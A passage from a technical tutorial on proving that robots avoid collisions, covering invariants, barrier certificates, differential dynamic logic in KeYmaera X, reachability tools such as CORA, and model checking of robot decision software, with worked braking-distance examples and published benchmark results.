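QUANTUM took six and a half minutes to build 649 cells for a curved road, and 14 minutes to build 1,630 when the canals were curved too. Both models contained dozens of unsafe cells, which Denman again had to eliminate using formulas for the exact motion.

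When the method succeeds, its result holds for all time. Two other tools that researchers had tried on such benchmarks, iSat/ODE and hydlogic, follow the system for a fixed number of steps, so their guarantees cover only those steps.

### Let software search for the invariant

An engineer who already has a function like f doesn't need the cells. Three checks are enough to prove that the braking robot is safe:

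- f is positive in every starting state.
- A positive f stays positive, because f′ is never negative.
- Every crash state has a negative f.

Finding the invariant is the hard part of proving a hybrid system safe. In theory, it is the only obstacle, according to *Pegasus* (Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues, 2020).

The recipe of taking repeated rates of change doesn't find f. The rate of d is −v, the rate of −v is b, and the rate of b is zero, so the recipe ends without ever producing v². A better approach is to write down a template with unknown coefficients, such as

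f = a₁d + a₂v + a₃v²,

and look for coefficients that make its rate zero. Here the rate is −a₁v − a₂b − 2a₃bv. For this to be zero at every speed, a₂ has to be zero and a₁ has to equal −2a₃b. Setting a₁ = 1 gives a₃ = −1/(2b), which is the function we found earlier by thinking about stopping distances.

Liu, Zhan and Zhao generalised this approach in *Computing Semi-algebraic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2011). Their method covers invariants that combine polynomial equations and inequalities with "and" and "or", and it can find one that fits the template if one exists. They also showed how a program can decide whether any proposed condition of this kind is an invariant of a system with polynomial equations. The program examines the rates of rates as well as the first rates, which resolves cases like the origin. There the first rates of p and q are zero, but the second rates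 are 2 and −2, so p must rise and q must fall.

In principle, a program could try larger and larger templates until one worked. But each unknown coefficient adds a variable to the arithmetic, and the running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. A general polynomial of degree four in six variables has 210 coefficients, so practical tools use faster methods that sometimes miss an invariant.

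One of these methods searches for a barrier certificate, a function that is at most zero in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never increases along the motion. For the braking robot, −f is a barrier certificate. The search is much easier if the program considers only polynomials that it can write as sums of squares, since such sums are never negative. It can then find the coefficients by numerical optimisation, but rounding can make them slightly wrong, so the candidate still needs an exact check.

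Pegasus combines barrier certificates with several other methods, including some based on signs. When KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, can't prove a safety property of some differential equations directly, it calls Pegasus for an invariant and then constructs its own proof that the invariant is correct. A mistake in Pegasus can therefore waste time but can't produce a false proof. The HHL prover, another tool for hybrid systems, relies on its search and checking programs being correct, so a bug in either could make its result wrong.

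Splitting the problem can also save time. If no trajectory can enter or leave the set of states where some function is zero, then none can cross from one side of it to the other, and a program can analyse each side separately. The set where f = 0 divides the braking robot's states in this way. Sogokon and colleagues used such splits, along with other proof rules, on 100 problems with mostly nonlinear equations, and many ran orders of magnitude faster than with a full table of cells. The later work on Pegasus used 150 problems and describes the results as very promising.

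If the search finds no invariant, the engineer still doesn't know whether the robot is unsafe. The braking robot that starts half a metre from the obstacle has no invariant that would prove it safe, because it crashes. But the search also finds nothing when a robot is safe and its invariant doesn't fit any of the templates. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to look for an actual crash or think of a better function.

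## Prove safe distances with numbers

Once the robot is braking, the condition f > 0 is enough to keep it safe. But the robot also has to decide when to brake, and because it makes decisions at intervals, it may drive on or even speed up for a moment when it should already be braking. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much distance such a robot needs and proves that it is enough. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a language for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems, and its theorem prover, KeYmaera X.

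### Write the robot as a program

A hybrid program describes the robot's software and its physics together. It can contain differential equations, and it can leave choices open.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Give x the value e |
| x := ∗ | Give x any value at all |
| ?F | Continue only if F is true |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α∗ | Repeat α any number of times |
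| {x′ = e & Q} | Follow the equation for any length of time while Q is true |

Let A be the strongest acceleration and T the longest delay before the robot can revise a decision, including sensing and computing. The braking robot then repeats this program any number of times:

((a := −b) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T}

Each pass is one decision followed by some motion. The robot may always brake, it may stay put once it has stopped, and it may accelerate only if the condition "safe" is true. The program doesn't specify which permitted option the robot takes, so a proof about the program covers every planning algorithm that chooses among these options.

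The formula [α]G means that G is true after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩G means that G is true after at least one run. The requirement for a fixed obstacle is

start → [robot] (d > 0).

A run may end after any number of passes and at any point in the motion, so a property that holds after every run holds at every moment of the drive.

### Find the distance the robot needs

KeYmaera X uses an invariant to prove a property of a loop, with the same three checks as for f. Here the invariant is d > v²/(2b), which is equivalent to f > 0. It is true at the start if the robot is standing still at some distance from the obstacle, and it implies d > 0.

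It takes more work to show that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant. The logic has a rule for each operator, and the rule for "either α or β" lets the prover check the robot's options one at a time. Braking leaves f unchanged, and a robot that stands still changes nothing. If the robot accelerates for the full time T, it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches the speed v + AT. It must still be able to stop from there, so it needs

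d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

This condition, "safe", matches the one Mitsch and colleagues use for fixed obstacles. At 2 metres per second, with A and b both 1 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot covers 0.205 metres before it can brake and 2.205 metres while braking, so it needs 2.41 metres in total.

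A robot at 2.2 metres is still safe, but it has to brake at once. Below 2 metres it can't stop in time, and the invariant guarantees that it never gets into that position.

The controller that Mitsch and colleagues analysed is modelled on the dynamic window algorithm, a 1997 method that considers only speeds from which the robot can stop. The algorithm's original definition of those speeds leaves out the reaction time, so it would allow a robot 2 metres from a wall to travel at 2 metres per second. If the robot then accelerates for a tenth of a second before braking, it hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second.

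Their robot drives in two dimensions along circular arcs. Sines and cosines of its heading would make the arithmetic undecidable, so they treat the two components of its direction as extra variables with their own polynomial equations. They also measure distance along each axis of the floor plan and require the larger of the two distances to exceed the limit. This simplifies the proof, but an obstacle on the diagonal must be about 1.4 times as far away as one straight ahead.

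### Who is responsible for a collision

No controller can prevent every collision with something that moves, because a person can walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove four kinds of safety, each of which divides the responsibility for avoiding collisions differently.

| Kind of safety | What the robot guarantees | When someone else is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never touches a fixed obstacle | Never |
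| Passive | It touches nothing while it is moving | When something runs into the robot after it has stopped |
| Passive friendly | It also leaves others enough room to stop | When they had that room and didn't brake |
| Passive orientation | It doesn't hit what it could see when it chose its path, and can stop within the area it saw | When something hits it from outside that area |

The braking robot's original requirement, always (d = 0 → v = 0), is passive safety.

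For passive safety, the robot has to allow for the obstacle's approach while it reacts and brakes. Stopping takes T + (v + AT)/b seconds, and an obstacle that moves at up to V covers at most V times that many metres in the meantime. In the example the robot needs 2.2 seconds to stop, so an obstacle moving at up to 1 metre per second adds 2.2 metres, and the total is 4.61 metres. This agrees with the paper's formula:

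d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + V)).

A passively safe robot may stop right in front of a forklift that can't brake in time. Passive friendly safety prevents this by adding the other vehicle's stopping distance to the required gap. That distance is V²/(2bₒ) + τV, where bₒ is the vehicle's weakest braking and τ its longest reaction time. For a second robot with the same brakes and delay, this adds 0.6 metres. The proof must also show that the other vehicle can stop in the space left for it, which takes a ⟨α⟩ formula, but it doesn't guarantee that the driver will brake.

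Passive orientation safety suits roads with lanes, where drivers are mainly responsible for what is ahead of them. It suits a hospital ward poorly, because people come out of side doors and, by this standard, the robot would not be at fault for hitting anyone it hadn't seen.

These definitions of blame apply only within the model. A court might still hold the manufacturer responsible for a robot that stops where people trip over it.

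### Allow for bad sensors and weak brakes

Real robots know their position and speed only approximately, and their brakes don't always deliver what the software asks for. Mitsch and colleagues prove passive safety for each of these errors separately. In each proof, the error may take any value up to a stated limit. Here is what that does to the 4.61 metres:

| Error | Change to the formula | Distance needed |
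|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.61 m |
| Measured position is off by up to 0.1 m | Add 0.1 | 4.71 m |
| Measured speed is off by up to 0.1 m/s | Replace v with the reading plus 0.1 | 4.94 m |
| Brake may deliver only half its force | Replace b with b/2 | 8.92 m |

The last row assumes the robot accelerates on a dry floor and then must brake on a wet one. For this robot, better information about the floor would help far more than a more accurate position sensor.

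An engineer can also take the limits from statistics, for example by setting V two standard deviations above people's average speed. The guarantee then holds only with some probability. If walking speeds follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 is faster than that limit, and the proof doesn't cover those people.

### What the proofs cost

The user writes a short script of hints, and KeYmaera X fills in the steps. These are the figures that Mitsch and colleagues report for a 2.4 GHz computer:

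| Proof | Lines of script | Steps by the prover | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | 12 | 30,355 | 89 s |
| Passive safety | 12 | 51,956 | 268 s |
| Passive friendly safety | 45 | 68,620 | 407 s |
| Passive orientation safety | 15 | 173,989 | 1,006 s |
| Crossing an intersection | 234 | 61,878 | 182 s |

The scripts are short because the authors already had the invariants, which they describe as the most important insight in all the proofs. Verifying a new robot will probably take more than 12 lines and 89 seconds, because its invariants have to be found first.

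Most of the time in the four safety proofs goes into real arithmetic, which KeYmaera X sends to outside programs. The prover checks its own logical steps in a small core, but it accepts those programs' answers without checking them. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, say that a verified replacement is under development. Their report covers the theorem provers in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. With scripts, KeYmaera X proved all eight larger case studies, two of them on robot collision avoidance, each in at most 32 seconds. Without any help, it proved five.

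### Enclose every future position

Reachability analysis starts from numerical ranges for the robot's state and calculates a set that contains every state the robot can reach over the next short interval. It repeats this step until the end of the period being checked. If no set overlaps an unsafe region, the robot is safe for that period.

Take the robot that starts 2.5 metres away at 1.8 to 2.0 metres per second, with a constant brake between 1.0 and 1.2. Rounding outwards, so that no real state is lost, gives these ranges:

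| Time | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.8 to 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 s | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.62 to 1.75 |
| 1 s | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| 1.5 s | 0 to 0.5 | 0.62 to 1.15 |
| 2 s | 0 | 0.5 to 1.15 |

A full analysis also encloses the motion between these times. For harder equations, the tools use more flexible shapes than boxes, because a box around a slanted set includes many states the robot can't reach. If these extra states build up, the enclosure may eventually touch an obstacle that the robot would have missed.

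Matthias Althoff, who wrote his 2010 dissertation on using reachability analysis to assess the safety of autonomous cars, co-develops CORA, a tool that also competes in ARCH-COMP. One of the competition's problems is a traffic scene from CommonRoad, a framework of scenarios for testing motion planning in autonomous cars. The car follows a planned path, with errors in its sensors and controls, and must avoid other traffic and the edges of the road. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2026), three tools verified that it does: JuliaReach in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573.

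JuliaReach solved an easier version of the problem, because it can't handle disturbances that change over time and treated them as unknown constants. Its proof doesn't cover a gust from the left followed by one from the right. The scenario also makes the problem easier for all three tools by assuming that the car's position is known to within 2 millimetres. A car that replans several times a second couldn't wait even 32 seconds for an answer.

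KeYmaera X found a proof for the same scene, but the final check failed because of a bug introduced while its developers were porting the tool to a new version of its programming language. We can learn little about the method from this failure, but it shows that verification tools have bugs too.

Linear equations allow much larger models. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give these times for CORA and JuliaReach:

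| Problem | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| Random system with 5,000 variables | 27 s | Not solved |
| Heat flow with 125,000 variables | 20 min | 53 min, at fixed moments only |
| Three vehicles in a platoon that can lose radio contact at any time | 8 s | 22 s |
| Electromechanical car brake with 1,001 switches in a tenth of a second | 23 s | 0.1 s |

The first row best shows what an ordinary user would get, because the organisers generated the random systems on the server, so the developers couldn't tune their tools to them. Neither tool solved the heat problem with a million variables. For the platoon, a stricter limit on the gaps between vehicles raised the times to 25 seconds for CORA and 180 for JuliaReach. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged both tools' results repeatable.

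Most of these results cover a limited time. CORA extended one platoon result to all future time by slightly enlarging the reachable set at 50 seconds and checking that the vehicles came back inside it. The robot in the earlier table doesn't need this step because it stops within 2 seconds.

Reachability analysis works better when the engineer has numbers for a particular manoeuvre and the equations are too awkward for a simple invariant. But the engineer must repeat the calculation for each new load, brake or starting range, whereas the formula for the safe distance needs only new values.

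### Find a barrier automatically

A program can search for the coefficients of a barrier certificate, such as −f for the braking robot. This makes certificates attractive when the equations are polynomial, the guarantee has to last forever and nobody has thought of an invariant. The tool PRoTECT tries polynomials of several degrees in parallel. It couldn't be used on the CommonRoad scene because the car's equations include a cosine, which it can't express, and the full set of requirements was too complex for it.

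Barrier certificates can also handle random disturbances, for which a hard guarantee may be impossible. Suppose a function is never negative, is at most 0.01 in every starting state, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises in expected value by at most 0.0001 per step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is then at most 0.01 + 100 × 0.0001, or 2%. Over 10,000 steps the bound is above 1 and gives no information, so the engineer must choose the time period carefully.

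### Compare the methods

| Method | What must be known | What it proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative simulation | Signs and directions of change | Which kinds of outcome are possible for every system that fits | Modelling skill, and false branches to remove |
| Sign abstraction | The equations and some useful functions | A property of every trajectory, for all time | Many small proofs, taking seconds to hours |
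| Differential dynamic logic | The equations, with symbols for unknown values | A formula that holds for all values and all time | An expert who can find the invariant |
| Reachability analysis | The equations and numerical ranges | Safety from one starting set, usually for a limited time | A new calculation for each change |
| Barrier certificate | Usually polynomial equations with numbers | Safety from one starting set, for all time, or a bound on the risk | A search that may find nothing |

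For the braking robot, the proof in differential dynamic logic gives a formula for the comparison that signs alone couldn't settle. Using the formula requires measuring the robot's braking strength and delay.

In one problem from the nonlinear category, the tools had to show that three concentrations in a chemical reaction still add up to the same total after 40 seconds, to within a small error. KeYmaera X proved this for all three versions of the problem in 0.2 seconds, because the rates of change cancel out exactly, as they do for f. The four reachability tools needed between 25 seconds and almost two hours per version. But their results also bound each concentration, which the short proof doesn't, so they would be more useful for checking whether any of them gets too high.

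### Are worst-case distances too cautious?

A robot that must keep 4.61 metres from everyone can't drive at 2 metres per second through a busy hospital. By the same formula, it may accelerate to only about 0.54 metres per second when a person is a metre away. An operator might reasonably conclude that a robot proved safe this way will always be in the way.

Most of that distance comes from braking and has little to do with the proof. Even with no reaction time, the robot needs 2 metres to brake, and a person walking towards it covers another 2 metres in that time. The delay and the possible acceleration add only 0.61 metres. To go faster around people, the robot needs better brakes. Tripling b raises the speed limit at a distance of one metre from 0.54 to about 1.27 metres per second, while halving the delay raises it only to 0.63.

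Some of the caution does come from simplifications, and Mitsch and colleagues remove several of them with further proofs:

- **The robot need not assume full acceleration.** If it checks the acceleration it has actually chosen, it may coast past the 2.41-metre limit for a fixed obstacle, down to 2.2 metres.
- **Turning in a tight circle is safer than the basic formula implies.** A robot that drives at 4 metres per second around a circle 2 metres long stays within 0.64 metres of where it started, but the basic formula allows for 4 metres of travel in one second. The refined version checks whether the obstacle can reach the circle.
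- **Different obstacles can have different speed limits.** With fixed obstacles, brakes of 1 and a delay of a twentieth of a second, the robot may pass a doorpost 25 centimetres away at 0.61 metres per second. If it has to treat the post as something that might move at 1 metre per second, the limit falls to about 0.13.

The last refinement makes the proof depend on perception. A robot that mistakes a person standing still for a post will leave too little room when the person starts to walk.

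Another reply is to update the numbers during the drive. The proofs hold for any values of the symbols, so a robot could use a lower V when only slow walkers are around. "Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs", from a group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, develops this idea by using KeYmaera X proofs to build runtime monitors that allow the robot to do more as it learns about its surroundings. This looks like the most promising answer to the objection, but what the robot has learned must still hold further along its route, and a floor that has been dry for fifty metres may have a puddle ahead.

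A cautious robot may never reach its destination. Mitsch and colleagues prove that their robot can reach a waypoint on a straight, empty lane, and that it can cross an intersection if the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed. These results show that the safety conditions still allow progress. The intersection result is hard to apply in a hospital corridor, because people stop in doorways to talk.

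## Check the software that chooses the robot's actions

The safe-distance proof leaves the choice between braking, standing still and accelerating to the robot's decision software. If a bug makes the robot accelerate with too little room, the proof no longer applies, because the software doesn't match the program in the model. If the software always brakes, the robot stays safe but does no useful work. Both faults are in discrete logic, which is much better suited to model checking than the physics of braking is.

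### What researchers have verified

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveyed about 60 papers published from 2007 to 2018. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and kept 181 papers from 20,764 search results. The earlier counts below come from a summary in *Verification for space robotics* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues).

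| Method | Papers in the 2019 survey | Papers in the 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 32 | 130 |
| Runtime verification | 3 | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 3 | 18 |
| Synthesis of plans | No such category | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | No such category | 15 |
| Several formal methods combined | 8 | 31 |

Synthesis means that a program constructs a plan or controller from the formula, instead of checking one that somebody else has written.

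The difference between the two columns doesn't measure growth, because the later survey includes the earlier years, used different databases and counted some papers under several methods. Its search terms also named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have favoured those methods. The later survey's year-by-year counts are better evidence. They show a substantial rise in runtime verification from 2013 and a rise from 2018 in papers that verify a machine-learning component, though there were no more than six of those in 2024.

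Of the 181 papers, 117 described the robot by states and transitions and only 12 by differential equations. So researchers have verified what robots decide far more often than how they move. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that model checking is popular partly because engineers can explain it to clients as "exhaustive testing".

### Check what the agent believes

Fisher's proposal to put high-level decisions in a separate component with explicit reasons has led to a method for checking it. The component is an agent with beliefs about the world, desires (its goal states) and intentions (the actions it has committed to). In Gwendolen, a programming language for such agents, each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of actions. For example, the braking robot could have a plan to brake when a new distance reading arrives and the agent believes the gap is too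 short.

An engineer would then check

always (the agent believes the gap is too short → eventually it brakes).

The formula refers to the agent's belief because the program has no other access to the gap. If it referred to the true gap, a dirty sensor could make the formula false even when the agent chose correctly given its information. We judge human pilots similarly, by what they knew at the time. As with the earlier formula about a detected person, the engineer still needs separate evidence about the sensor.

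AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen, checks the agent's program code directly, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent. But it has to consider everything the sensors might report at every step.

Cardoso and colleagues used AJPF on an agent that drives a simulated copy of NASA's Curiosity rover between four waypoints on Mars. The rover takes pictures at A and D with its arm retracted and camera mast up, and handles soil and rock at B and C with its arm out and mast down. Among other properties, they verified that whenever the agent moves to waypoint A, it eventually believes it is patrolling A. This rules out an agent that sets off and then loses track of its task. The result doesn't show that the rover reaches A, since a rover stuck in sand could satisfy the property if its software wrongly reported progress.

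Luckcuck and colleagues list a similar study of a pilotless aircraft, in which researchers used AJPF and the model checker SPIN to produce evidence for certification. Their list also includes a Care-O-bot domestic assistant in an experimental house.

The model can also include people as agents. In another case from Cardoso and colleagues, a rover assists an astronaut, who may choose construction, surveying, a filmed spacewalk or some other activity. The model leaves this choice open, so a model checker can examine how the rover responds to each activity.

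### Search for a plan while the robot drives

Engineers usually run a model checker before a robot goes into service. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) ran one on the robot itself to choose manoeuvres around obstacles. Their robot can drive straight, turn left or turn right, and its laser scanner measures the surroundings about five times a second.

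The program predicts the result of a manoeuvre by shifting the laser points. Suppose the robot needs a clear circle of radius 0.2 metres to turn in, and there is a box 1 metre ahead. The robot can drive 0.8 metres before it has to turn, so the program subtracts 0.8 from the forward coordinate of every point. A wall point that was 0.9 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the left is now 0.1 metres ahead and still 0.5 metres to the left. It lies in the strip the robot would drive along after a left turn, so that route is blocked. If the strip on the right is empty, the robot can turn right and drive on.

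If both sides are blocked, the program measures how far away the obstacles are. When there is hardly any room on either side, the robot turns twice in the same direction and goes back the way it came. Otherwise, it can drive sideways for a while and turn again. The whole model has 15 states, and the program labels them afresh each time it needs a plan. "Safe" means that the robot has room to manoeuvre there, and "horizon" means that the way ahead looks clear. The model checker then tests the claim

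not (safe until (safe and horizon)),

which denies that any safe route leads to open space. If the claim is false, the counterexample is such a route, and the robot follows it.

On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer with 1 gigabyte of memory, finding a plan took between 2.5 and 21.6 milliseconds. In an earlier project that connected SPIN to a simulated car, the search took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages raised the delay to about 3 seconds. Chandler and colleagues avoided this extra delay by writing a small checker specifically for their model.

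They compared the planner with a controller that reacts to one obstacle at a time:

| Trial | Reactive controller | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end, 45 runs each | 3 collisions | No collisions |
| Playground, two 5-minute runs each | 6 collisions | No collisions |
| Time in the playground's dead end, per run | 89 s and 79 s | 0 s and 12 s |

The planner also took shorter paths out of the first dead end. The collision counts are fairly weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, there would still be about a one in eight chance that all three collisions in the first trial happened with the reactive method. The playground result is more lopsided, but it comes from only two runs per method.

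Chandler and colleagues add two informal proofs. In one, they define getting trapped in a corner as alternating between left and right turns, and conclude that this can't happen because a left turn never comes directly before a right turn. But every plan ends with driving straight, so the robot could still alternate between left and right turns, driving a few centimetres after each. In one playground run, it needed three plans in a row to get away from the dead end.

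The other proof shows that no obstacle enters the safe circle while the robot drives straight, because the robot reacts to anything in a strip just outside the circle. The printed formula for the strip's far edge leaves out the circle's radius, although the proof uses it. With a radius of 0.2 metres and 0.05 metres of travel between scans, the strip would start at 0.2 metres and end at 0.05 metres, so it would be empty. The correct far edge is 0.25 metres.

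The method also assumes that nothing else moves, and the robot has no destination. In a hospital corridor, somebody could block the way back while the robot is turning around.

### Check a lane change with regions

Some decisions depend more on which regions overlap than on exact coordinates. For example, when a robot moves from the left lane of a warehouse aisle to the right one, the continuity rule for regions requires it to overlap the right lane before it is fully inside that lane. A planner that records only "in the left lane" and then "in the right lane" skips the period when the robot is partly in both, and it may signal too early to the robot behind that the left lane is free.

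The multi-lane spatial logic, which Martin Hilscher and colleagues introduced in 2011 for motorway traffic, represents this period explicitly. Each vehicle has a reservation, the stretch of lane it occupies or needs for stopping. Before changing lanes, it makes a claim on a stretch of the new lane, similar to a driver using a turn signal. Traffic is safe if no two vehicles' reservations ever overlap.

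Suppose that both robots in the aisle are half a metre long and travel at 2 metres per second. With the brakes and delay from the earlier example, each needs 2.41 metres ahead of it to stop. The first robot's rear is at the 10-metre mark in the left lane, so its claim in the right lane runs from 10 to 12.91 metres. What it may do depends on the robot coming up behind in the right lane:

| Front of the robot behind | Its reservation | Overlap with the claim | Decision |
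|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m | 7.0 to 9.91 m | None | Turn the claim into a reservation and change lanes |
| 8.0 m | 7.5 to 10.41 m | 0.41 m | Withdraw the claim and stay |

During the change, the first robot holds reservations in both lanes. It gives up the old one when it has left that lane completely.

The safety proof covers each possible step from a situation with no overlapping reservations. Making or withdrawing a claim doesn't change any reservation. Turning a claim into a reservation is safe if the robot has just checked for overlaps and nothing changes between the check and the reservation. Giving up a lane can only remove overlaps. The remaining step is driving along the lane, where each robot has to keep its distance. The safe-distance proofs cover this step, so the lane-change proof needs no differential equations.

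Before changing lanes, a robot has to check other robots' claims as well as their reservations. In an aisle with three lanes, robots on the outer lanes might both claim the same stretch of the middle one. If they checked only reservations, both would find it free and move in. If they also check claims, both may withdraw, try again at the same moment and withdraw again. This is safe, but they could repeat it forever without changing lanes, so the designer needs to add a priority rule or random waiting times.

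Navigation rules can also use qualitative descriptions. When two power-driven ships are on crossing courses and risk colliding, the ship that has the other on its right must keep out of the way. A program can check this from the other ship's direction and the way the courses cross, without exact positions. If robots at a crossroads follow a similar rule, "wait for anyone on your right", two robots won't block each other. But if four arrive together, each has another on its right and none of them moves. A designer who considers robots only in pairs may miss this deadlock, but a model checker finds it easily.

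### Software made of communicating modules

A robot's decisions usually come from several programs that send one another messages. Suppose the braking robot's planner has the states "driving", "turning" and "braking", and responds to the message "too close" while driving but not while turning. If the message arrives during a turn, the planner never calls the brake. A test reveals this only if the message happens to arrive during a turn, whereas a model checker tries every order of events that the model allows.

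RoboChart lets engineers describe a robot's software as state machines in a notation based on UML, a standard language for software diagrams. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, it supports both model checking and theorem proving, and its tool generates C++ code from the diagrams. The tool does not yet install the code automatically in ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages.

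*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for ROS 2, the second generation of the ROS framework. Engineers describe the nodes and the environment as state machines. The tool reads these along with the robot's behaviour tree, a common way to organise tasks and the conditions for starting them. It translates the state machines and the tree into a probabilistic model for a model checker.

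The case study is an assembly robot that may drop the block it is carrying. The requirement is that the move succeeds or, if it is aborted, that the robot begins a recovery within a time limit. The model consisted of 14 state machines, and the checker reported that the requirement held with a probability of 0.499. The block fell half the time in this model, so the robot must have failed the requirement almost every time the block fell. The behaviour tree checked for a fallen block only before the move began. After the engineers replaced one node with a version that keeps checking, the reported probability was 1.

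The check took less than a second because it was statistical. The program simulates random runs of the model until it can estimate the probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. By a standard bound,

ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

runs are always enough, however many states the model has. The price is that a reported probability of 1 guarantees only that the true value is at least 0.99, at that level of confidence. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs would probably not show up at all. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases. In a test on grids of increasing size, its running time grew linearly while that of BehaVerify, an exhaustive tool, grew exponentially, but the two tools were not giving the same guarantee.

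Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, searched a model exhaustively. Timed Rebeca is a modelling language for programs that exchange messages with delays and deadlines. Their model has five robots on crossing routes over a map of 50 by 50 cells. They also wrote matching ROS 2 code and simulated each set-up five times:

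| Speeds (m/s) | Waits before finding another route | Time between scans | Model checker | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.5 to 3 s | 0.1 s | No collision in 19,264 states | 0 of 5 |
| Four at 0.3, one at 0.7 | 1.5 to 3 s | 0.1 s | No collision in 20,554 states | 0 of 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 1.5 to 3 s | 0.1 s | No collision in 15,747 states | 0 of 5 |
| All 0.5 | All 1.5 s | 0.1 s | Collision, after 6,816 states | 2 of 5 |
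| All 0.9 | 1.5 to 3 s | 0.14 s | Collision, after 3,074 states | 3 of 5 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.5 to 3 s | 0.14 s | Collision, after 1,740 states | 5 of 5 |

The fourth row is the most useful because a cautious designer might well choose its set-up. All the robots are fairly slow and behave identically, yet they can collide, while a mixed group with speeds up to 0.9 does not. Trinh and colleagues explain that identical robots tend to reach the crossings together. A single simulation of this set-up would probably have shown no collision. The model checker took about half a second to search all the states in the first row.

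The robots in the model hop from cell to cell, so the model could miss a collision between two hops. To prevent this, Trinh and colleagues require cells narrower than the robot's length divided by √2. Their robots are 0.4 metres long, so the cells must be narrower than 0.28 metres, and they are 0.255 metres wide. The researchers also require a robot to take longer than two scan intervals to cross a cell. With a scan every 0.1 seconds, the speed limit is 0.255/0.2, or about 1.28 metres per second, and with one every 0.14 seconds it is 0.91. Only the last set-up breaks the speed limit. The other two that failed obey it, so robots that obey it can still be unsafe.

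They support these rules with analysis and experiments, but not a full proof, and they wrote both the model and the code by hand. Their arrival property shows only that all the robots reach their targets on at least one path. To check it, they claim that the robots never all arrive and let the search stop when it finds a counterexample. The search may stop before it reaches a path with a collision, so anyone who copies this method should check for collisions in a separate run.

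### Contain the state explosion

The Timed Rebeca model grew to 434,615 states with ten robots instead of five, on a larger map but with routes of similar length. With more robots or longer routes, the checker used up the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory. This is partly because every state includes each robot's full planned path, so storing paths more compactly would help.

A better data structure only postpones the problem, because the numbers of states multiply. If 14 modules have five states each, they have about 6 billion combinations, even before we count messages on their way from one module to another. Checking the modules one at a time involves only 70 states. For this to prove anything about the whole robot, each module needs an assume-guarantee contract, and the contracts have to fit together. Here is a possible set for the braking robot at 2 metres per second, approaching a fixed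 obstacle:

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The obstacle is within 5 m | A distance reading that is wrong by at most 0.1 m, within 0.04 s |
| Planner | A reading of that accuracy | A brake command if the reading is 2.51 m or less, within 0.05 s |
| Brake controller | A brake command | Full braking, within 0.01 s |

If each module's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, the chain guarantees that the robot applies full braking within 0.1 seconds whenever the obstacle is 2.41 metres away or less. These are the distance and delay that the safe-distance proof requires. An engineer can then replace the planner and check only that the new one meets the same contract.

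The composition rules of Luckcuck and colleagues cover chains like this one, as well as modules that send output to several others and modules that combine several inputs. Their contracts guarantee only that each output "eventually" arrives, which a brake command would satisfy even if it arrived after the crash, so they can't establish the 0.1-second limit. Luckcuck and colleagues expect engineers to add precise time limits later in development.

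Contracts also let engineers use a different method for each module. In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, a model checker couldn't verify a rover's route planner on grids larger than 4 by 4. The team switched to Event-B, a method based on theorem proving, and proved the requirements for grids of any size. To do so, they had to replace the detailed model of the planner with a simpler and possibly less accurate one.

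The modular approach can also leave out software that needs checking. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest simplifying a large system by removing nodes from well-tested libraries, such as a standard ROS library for path planning. This could leave the path planner unchecked in a robot whose path matters to safety.

Cardoso and colleagues tried to quantify the confidence that a mixture of methods justifies. Their example rover has four modules, and each can get one point for testing, one for simulation-based testing and one for formal methods. The planner and the agent that chooses among its plans get three points each, the hardware interface two, and the vision system one. The total is 9 out of 12, which they report as 75% confidence. That number is hard to interpret because a proof counts no more than a test and an average hides the weakest module. If the vision system overlooks an obstacle, the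 rover can hit it even though the planner and the agent both have full marks.

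## Bound the errors of learned perception and control

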